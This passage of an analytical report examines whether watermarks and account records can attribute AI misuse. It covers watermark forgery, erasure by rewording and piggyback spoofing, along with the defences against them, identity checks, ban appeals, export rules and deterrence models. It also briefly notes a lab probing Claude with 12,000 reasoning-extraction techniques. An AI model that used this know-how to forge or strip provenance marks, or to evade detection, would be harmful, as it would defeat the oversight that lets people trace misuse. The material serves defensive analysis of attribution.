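A relay service could exceed the limit on colluding accounts by sending each of a scammer's messages through a different account. The collected messages would then contain fragments of many identifiers.

The last assumption is also unrealistic, because customers publish text that a model wrote for them. If a firm's blog posts carried its identifier, anyone could copy passages from them into a phishing email. The proof does not cover this attack, since the copier never used the firm's account and the firm never joined the group.

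### Forged marks

Copying from the blog would be a form of piggyback spoofing, in which an attacker adds harmful content to text that already carries a genuine watermark. *DualGuard* (2025) explains that this exploits the robustness of watermarks. A watermark that survives a customer's light editing also survives an attacker's, so the attacker doesn't need to understand how it works.

Attackers can also learn to imitate a mark by collecting marked answers and training another model to reproduce the pattern, without seeing the key. *RLSpoofer* (2026) needed only a limited number of examples to do this, each pairing a human text with a marked rewrite.

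The best published figures for watermarks that carry a message come from *StealthInk* (2025). In one test, detectors accepted about 70 and 98 percent of forgeries of two earlier methods' marks, but only 29 percent of forgeries of StealthInk's. This understates the difference, because StealthInk's detector could accept up to 10 percent of ordinary text as marked, while the limit for the other two was 0.1 percent. But the marks in this test carried only one or two bits, far fewer than an account number needs.

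Such tests measure whether a detector accepts forged text as watermarked. A forger who wanted to frame a particular customer would also have to reproduce that customer's identifier, and would probably need a collection of that customer's texts. Similarly, in the authorship experiments, imitating a particular person's writing was harder than avoiding recognition.

Public knowledge of a method also helps attackers. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who reads how a watermark works and then chooses whether to erase or forge it. Rewording the text tended to remove watermarks that were hard to learn, and those that survived were easier to forge. Every existing watermark they compared failed against one attack or the other. Their own design depends on the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. Rewording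 removed about half of its signal, compared with two-thirds for the best alternative.

The likelihood of forgery limits how much a watermark match can prove, even if marks rarely match by coincidence. The same was true of the file header in Olympic Destroyer.

### Telling a forgery from a genuine mark

A forger who learns from examples copies the mark better in phrases that the examples contained. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) based a statistical test on this difference, as *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) explains. The test measures whether green tokens are concentrated in common word sequences. In this invented example, both texts have 130 green tokens out of 200, so an ordinary detector could not tell them apart:

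| | Green among 120 tokens in common phrases | Green among 80 tokens in rare phrases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine text | 78 (65%) | 52 (65%) | 130 |
| Forged text | 90 (75%) | 40 (50%) | 130 |

The forger reproduces the watermark no better than chance in rare phrases. A forger with more examples to learn from could do better, and in a short text the difference between a forged watermark and a real one could easily be luck.

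Providers can also make forgery harder in advance. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery* proposes that a provider choose at random among several secret keys. A forger who collects answers doesn't know which of them share a key, and may learn a mixture that no genuine text would contain. The paper also describes a scheme by Zhou and colleagues that adds two signals, a coarse one to help detection and a fine one for checking whether the text is intact. Such checks could help against piggyback spoofing, where the copied mark would otherwise pass because it is genuine. *DualGuard* describes another watermark for this purpose, intended to detect altered text and trace its source.

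Keeping the detector private may help too. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) cites research in which attackers forged a watermark using a detector that scored each sentence. Restricting access makes such attacks harder, but it also prevents an accused customer from checking the evidence.

### What providers mark today

No major provider has announced that it marks text by account, and two have said they don't. Anthropic says Claude's watermark can't be traced to a specific person, organisation or chat. OpenAI says its signals contain no details about the user, organisation or prompt. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes a statement that Google had put its SynthID-Text watermark into the Gemini chatbots by October 2024. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, so the method does not require an account identifier.

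Providers have recently adopted watermarks mainly because the EU's AI Act requires them to make generated text identifiable by machines, as OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains. A yes-or-no mark is enough for that, and adding an account identifier would create privacy risks. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting identifiers, and warns against relying on a watermark alone as evidence in high-stakes cases.

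Existing watermarks also miss much of the misuse that providers investigate. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and its API customers must turn the watermark on, which someone planning fraud is unlikely to do. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. But the EU's code of practice does not require watermarks on code or on texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Much malware and many phishing messages fall into these two categories.

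A yes-or-no mark could still help an investigator decide whose records to search. If the police find a long scam letter with Claude's mark, they can ask Anthropic to look for it among its stored outputs instead of approaching every AI company. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists law enforcement among the groups that can apply to use Anthropic's detector. OpenAI currently limits access to its text detector to organisations that study the technology. If a text has no mark, either company's model may still have written it, because editing may have removed the mark.

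### What a perfect watermark would leave unknown

Even a watermark that nobody could erase or forge, and that always identified the right account, would not identify the operator. The request may have come from a thief with a stolen key, a relay's customer or a visitor to a company's public chatbot, and the watermark would be the same in all three cases. The formal definition of framing does not cover this problem, because it treats each account as a user. When a thief uses a stolen key, the definition counts the owner's account as one of the colluders, so naming that account is a success under the definition.

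The account holder may not have asked for anything harmful. Anthropic says its watermark shows that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If the mark included an account number, someone who used Claude to translate a foreign scam letter to warn their relatives would have their own number on the translation. An investigator who found it online would trace it to the right account but might mistake the account holder for the scammer.

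The investigator would need the prompt to tell whether the user had asked for a scam letter or pasted one in. The time and network address of the request could help show whether someone had stolen access to the account. A watermark contains none of this, so the investigator would need stored records even if the watermark were perfect. If the provider had deleted them, the investigator would have only an account number and perhaps a billing name, which might belong to a relay that had closed long before.

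## Choosing a response when the account may be the wrong one

A provider can block a harmful request without knowing who sent it, but an account number and a doubtful billing name would be a poor reason to send the police to someone's home. The table lists possible responses roughly in order of the harm a mistake would do.

| Response | What the provider has to get right | Who suffers from a mistake |
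|---|---|---|
| Block one request | The content of the request | A user who gets no answer |
| Ask for identification | That something about the account is suspicious | A user who has to hand over documents, or has none |
| Suspend a key and tell its owner | That someone is misusing the credential | Everyone who relies on the owner's software |
| Ban the account | That the account holder is responsible, or that the account is fraudulent | A customer who loses access |
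| Tell other providers | That the addresses, cards or names belong to the operator | A customer who may lose several services at once |
| Report someone to the police | Which person directed the requests | A suspect who may face a search or arrest |
| Name a state | The sponsor | A whole country, if sanctions or retaliation follow |

The order is only a judgement, and it depends on the customer. Suspending the API key behind a hospital's software could do more harm than banning a hobbyist.

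A report to the authorities doesn't always have to identify a person. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, an American centre that collects reports of child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. For such a report the company has to be right about the file, and police can then find out who uploaded it.

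A provider can also ban someone on grounds that are easier to establish than bad intentions. In May 2026 Anthropic banned two researchers who had used Claude to study toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. It banned them for evading its regional restrictions, so it had to be right about where they were but not about why they were studying the toxins. Anthropic said it was not claiming that they intended harm, and it withheld their institutions and countries.

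### When most alarms are false

Even a detector that seems accurate can flag mostly the wrong accounts. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to one campaign, and a detector flags 99 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 99 of the campaign's accounts and about 1,000 others, so only about 9 percent of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign.

A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose it appears on 90 percent of the campaign's accounts and 1 percent of the others, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. About 89 campaign accounts and 10 others would then show both signals, so about 90 percent of the accounts with both would belong to the campaign.

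The gain depends on the two signals' errors being independent. Suppose the first signal is the campaign's prompt template and the second is its network addresses. If the operators start using stolen keys, their requests put both signals on innocent customers' accounts. The table assumes that the second signal appears on 90 percent of those accounts, the same rate as on the campaign's own accounts.

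| False alarms that stolen keys caused (of 1,000) | Campaign accounts with both signals | Other accounts with both signals | Share that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 89 | 99 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 89 | 900 | 9% |

In the bottom row, the second signal adds nothing. The copied features in Olympic Destroyer had limited value for the same reason, since one decision to imitate Lazarus could explain several matches.

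But the 900 alarms in that row are wrong only about the owners. Someone else is misusing their keys, so the provider would be right to suspend all 900 keys and tell the owners. It would be wrong to ban the owners or give their names to the police.

How sure a provider should be before it bans an account depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a wrongful ban does harm W and leaving a culprit alone does harm M, a ban does less expected harm than inaction when the probability of guilt is above W / (W + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrongful ban is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 percent, and the provider would need two signals with independent errors just to reach it.

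### Asking for identification

An identity check suits cases where the evidence is too weak for a ban. Anthropic says that it may require verification when it sees signs of possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an individual needs a physical, government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and photographs. Honest people can fail because of a blurry picture or an expired passport, so users get several attempts and can then ask for help.

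Suppose the provider in the example asks all 1,099 flagged account holders for identification and bans those who fail the check. If 95 percent of the honest customers and 20 percent of the campaign's accounts pass, it bans about 50 honest customers and 79 campaign accounts. That is far better than banning 1,000 honest customers, but nearly two-fifths of the bans are still wrong. If the campaign has stolen identities and 80 percent of its accounts pass, the provider bans the same 50 honest customers but only about 20 campaign accounts.

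Criminals already collect such identities. Anthropic found that GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal operator that stole AI companies' keys, also stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Separately, it sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed a real service's identity check. When the victims completed the check, the operator captured their documents and logged-in sessions. Requiring a live selfie would not have prevented this, because the victims were taking the check themselves.

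A passed identity check shows that a real person once took part, but not that this person controls the account now. It also makes some errors worse, because a mistaken investigation of a stolen identity leads to an innocent person with a genuine passport on file, whereas an invented name may lead to nobody. A provider can reduce this risk by repeating the check when an account's behaviour changes, since the operator would then need the victim to take part again.

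### Acting against a network and warning others

Banning accounts one at a time often achieves little. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's bans alone could not have stopped the work. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments.

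Anthropic took broader action against a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which conversed with at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. Anthropic banned the studio's many throwaway organisations and its employees' own accounts. A wider ban like this depends on more attributions being correct. To ban an employee's account, a provider has to know that the person works for the studio. It also has to know that the person used the account for the scheme, unless it is willing to punish people for their employer's conduct.

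In this case Anthropic notified the other AI companies whose models had helped to write replies and make images, and gave Apple and Google details about the apps. It published only the infrastructure that it judged the operators controlled. This is a sensible precaution, because publishing a shared proxy's address could lead other companies to block the proxy's innocent users.

Anthropic had already said in February it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing can stop an operator from moving to another service, but it can also spread a mistake. If one provider wrongly lists a customer's payment card as an indicator of misuse and three others ban the customer because of it, all four bans rest on one piece of evidence. A provider that receives an indicator should treat it as a reason to examine its own records. It should also know when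 the sender last saw the indicator, since an IP address that a relay rented in May could belong to an unrelated business by July.

### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives figures for bans and appeals in late 2024, and Anthropic has published the same kinds of figures for later periods. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
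|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and the number in the first half of 2026 was more than 16 times that. The share of successful appeals roughly tripled between the last two rows. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

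The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4 percent of all bans in the period, but the share of wrongful bans could be much higher because few people appealed. If those who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, and many of the accounts may have been fakes that nobody would defend. Some successful appeals may also have been second chances for people who had broken the rules.

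None of these figures separates errors about content from errors about identity. Anthropic may have overturned a ban because a harmless request had looked harmful, or because a thief had used the account to send a harmful one.

Appeals are also least useful to some victims of deception. Anthropic requires users to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which an owner may be unable to do if a thief has changed the password. Someone whose stolen passport was used to open an account may not know the account exists, and a relay's customers have no account of their own.

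### American proposals to verify foreign customers

Providers currently choose most of these checks themselves. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to check the identities of foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, these companies and their foreign resellers would have to collect names, addresses, payment sources, contact details and network addresses, and verify both the account owners and the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer.

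The proposal is not in force. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised, and no final rule appears to have followed. A presidential notice of March 2025 on govinfo still referred to the January 2021 executive order that called for the checks. President Trump had by then revoked a later order on AI, from October 2023. Even if the bureau finalised the rule, it might not cover a company that only sells a model's answers, because such a company does not rent out the computers.

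A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export controls had not previously stopped data centres from offering remote access.

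Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for exporters of advanced chips. They need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

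This gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but it is not the general duty to verify foreign customers that the bureau proposed in 2024. Establishing ownership is also harder than an ordinary identity check, because a passport can confirm who opened an account for a shell company without revealing the company's parent.

### Deterrence when the defender may blame the wrong party

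Besides stopping an operator, a response may discourage others. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied how this works when a state cannot be sure who attacked it. Their game has one defender and several potential attackers, and proceeds as follows:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. A successful attack is worth x to the attacker, and suffering retaliation costs 1.
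2. The defender sees a signal, which may be misleading. It can miss an attack, imagine one that never happened, or suspect the wrong party.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation is worth y to the defender if the target is guilty and y − 1 if the target is innocent, where y is between 0 and 1.

The defender does best by retaliating when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure. This is the same rule as for bans, with 1 − y as the harm of punishing an innocent party and y as the benefit of punishing a guilty one. An attacker attacks when x is greater than the extra risk of retaliation from attacking.

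When one attacker becomes more aggressive, others do too. Suppose a clue fits two attackers, A and B, equally well. If they attack equally often, each is 50 percent likely to be responsible when the clue appears. If A starts to attack four times as often as B, the probabilities become 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The defender now retaliates mainly against A, so B can attack more safely and does so more often. B may still be punished for some of A's attacks, but this doesn't deter B, because B can't avoid that punishment by holding back.

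States that focus their retaliation on the most likely suspects can therefore encourage others to attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that habitually retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that improvements such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly always strengthen deterrence, but detecting attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it. In one hypothetical example, the defender, Iran, needs to be more than 75 percent sure before it retaliates. The table shows how likely Iran is to see each signal when Israel or Saudi Arabia attacks.

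| Attacker | Iran sees nothing | The attack looks Israeli | The attack looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. An attack that looks Israeli is about 76 percent likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates after both.

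After the improvement, Iran notices every Israeli attack, but those it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is only 38 percent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. This lowers the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

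More precise evidence can have a similar effect. In another example, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but lacks the code, American analysts become less confident that North Korea did it. The code appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks, so the hackers gain more from the added doubt about their other attacks than they lose from being identified when the code appears. They therefore take a third of their opportunities to attack, up from a quarter.

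The model also predicts that, other things being equal, impostors planting false flags prefer to imitate attackers who are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a clue that points to such an attacker is especially convincing. Impostors therefore have reason to imitate a well-known operator with a distinctive style.

### When the punishment is a ban

A ban usually hurts an operator much less than retaliation hurts a state. In the model, the extra risk of retaliation cannot exceed 1, so an attacker whose x is greater than 1 will attack no matter what the defender does. If access to an AI model is worth $100 to an operator and replacing a banned account costs $5, x is 100/5, or 20. The virology platform's quick return suggests that bans alone do little to deter such operators.

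But a ban can be worthwhile even if it deters nobody, because it interrupts the misuse. When several customers share a pool of fraudulent accounts, the provider can also ban the accounts without knowing who sent what, so better detection is less likely to paralyse it than it was to paralyse Iran. The risk of paralysis returns if the provider wants to name a laboratory or report a person.

The effect of one aggressive attacker on the others is probably weaker too. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an innocent suspect is another potential attacker, but an account that a provider wrongly flags will often belong to an ordinary customer who would never have misused the AI. They contrast their mechanism with "crime waves", in which each crime leaves the police less time for the others. The crime-wave mechanism may fit a provider better, since a campaign with thousands of accounts can keep investigators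 busy while smaller operators go unnoticed.

The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's information is. Providers keep their detection methods secret, but operators can learn by trial and error. One laboratory tested over 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Another difference is who is harmed by mistakes. A state that retaliates against an innocent country suffers part of the harm, and the model counts all of the harm as a loss to the defender. A provider that bans an innocent customer may lose only a subscription, while the customer loses work or income. The provider may therefore ban people on weaker evidence than it would if it suffered all of the harm itself. A working appeal process reduces this problem, because a provider can reverse a ban more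 easily than a state can undo a military strike.

Providers can commit to a response in advance more easily than states can, because software can apply a fixed rule, such as a ban after a failed identity check, without anyone deciding case by case. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance deters every attacker better, though the best policy may be milder than usual after very ambiguous signals. A fixed rule could also prevent the problem in the North Korean example, because the provider would keep acting on the older clue after finding a better one.

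Announcing a policy may help as well. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate. A provider could similarly deter misuse by publishing accounts of its bans, although operators who have returned after a ban will know how little it hurt them.

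Baliga and colleagues show that giving a defender an additional, weaker weapon can reduce deterrence, because an unsure defender may use it instead of the stronger one. With identity checks, an operator who once risked an immediate ban may risk only a request for documents. But the request, unlike a weaker weapon, also produces evidence, and an operator who cannot provide the documents loses the account anyway. The loss of deterrence would matter most if stolen identities became cheap, because the check would then neither discourage operators nor stop them.
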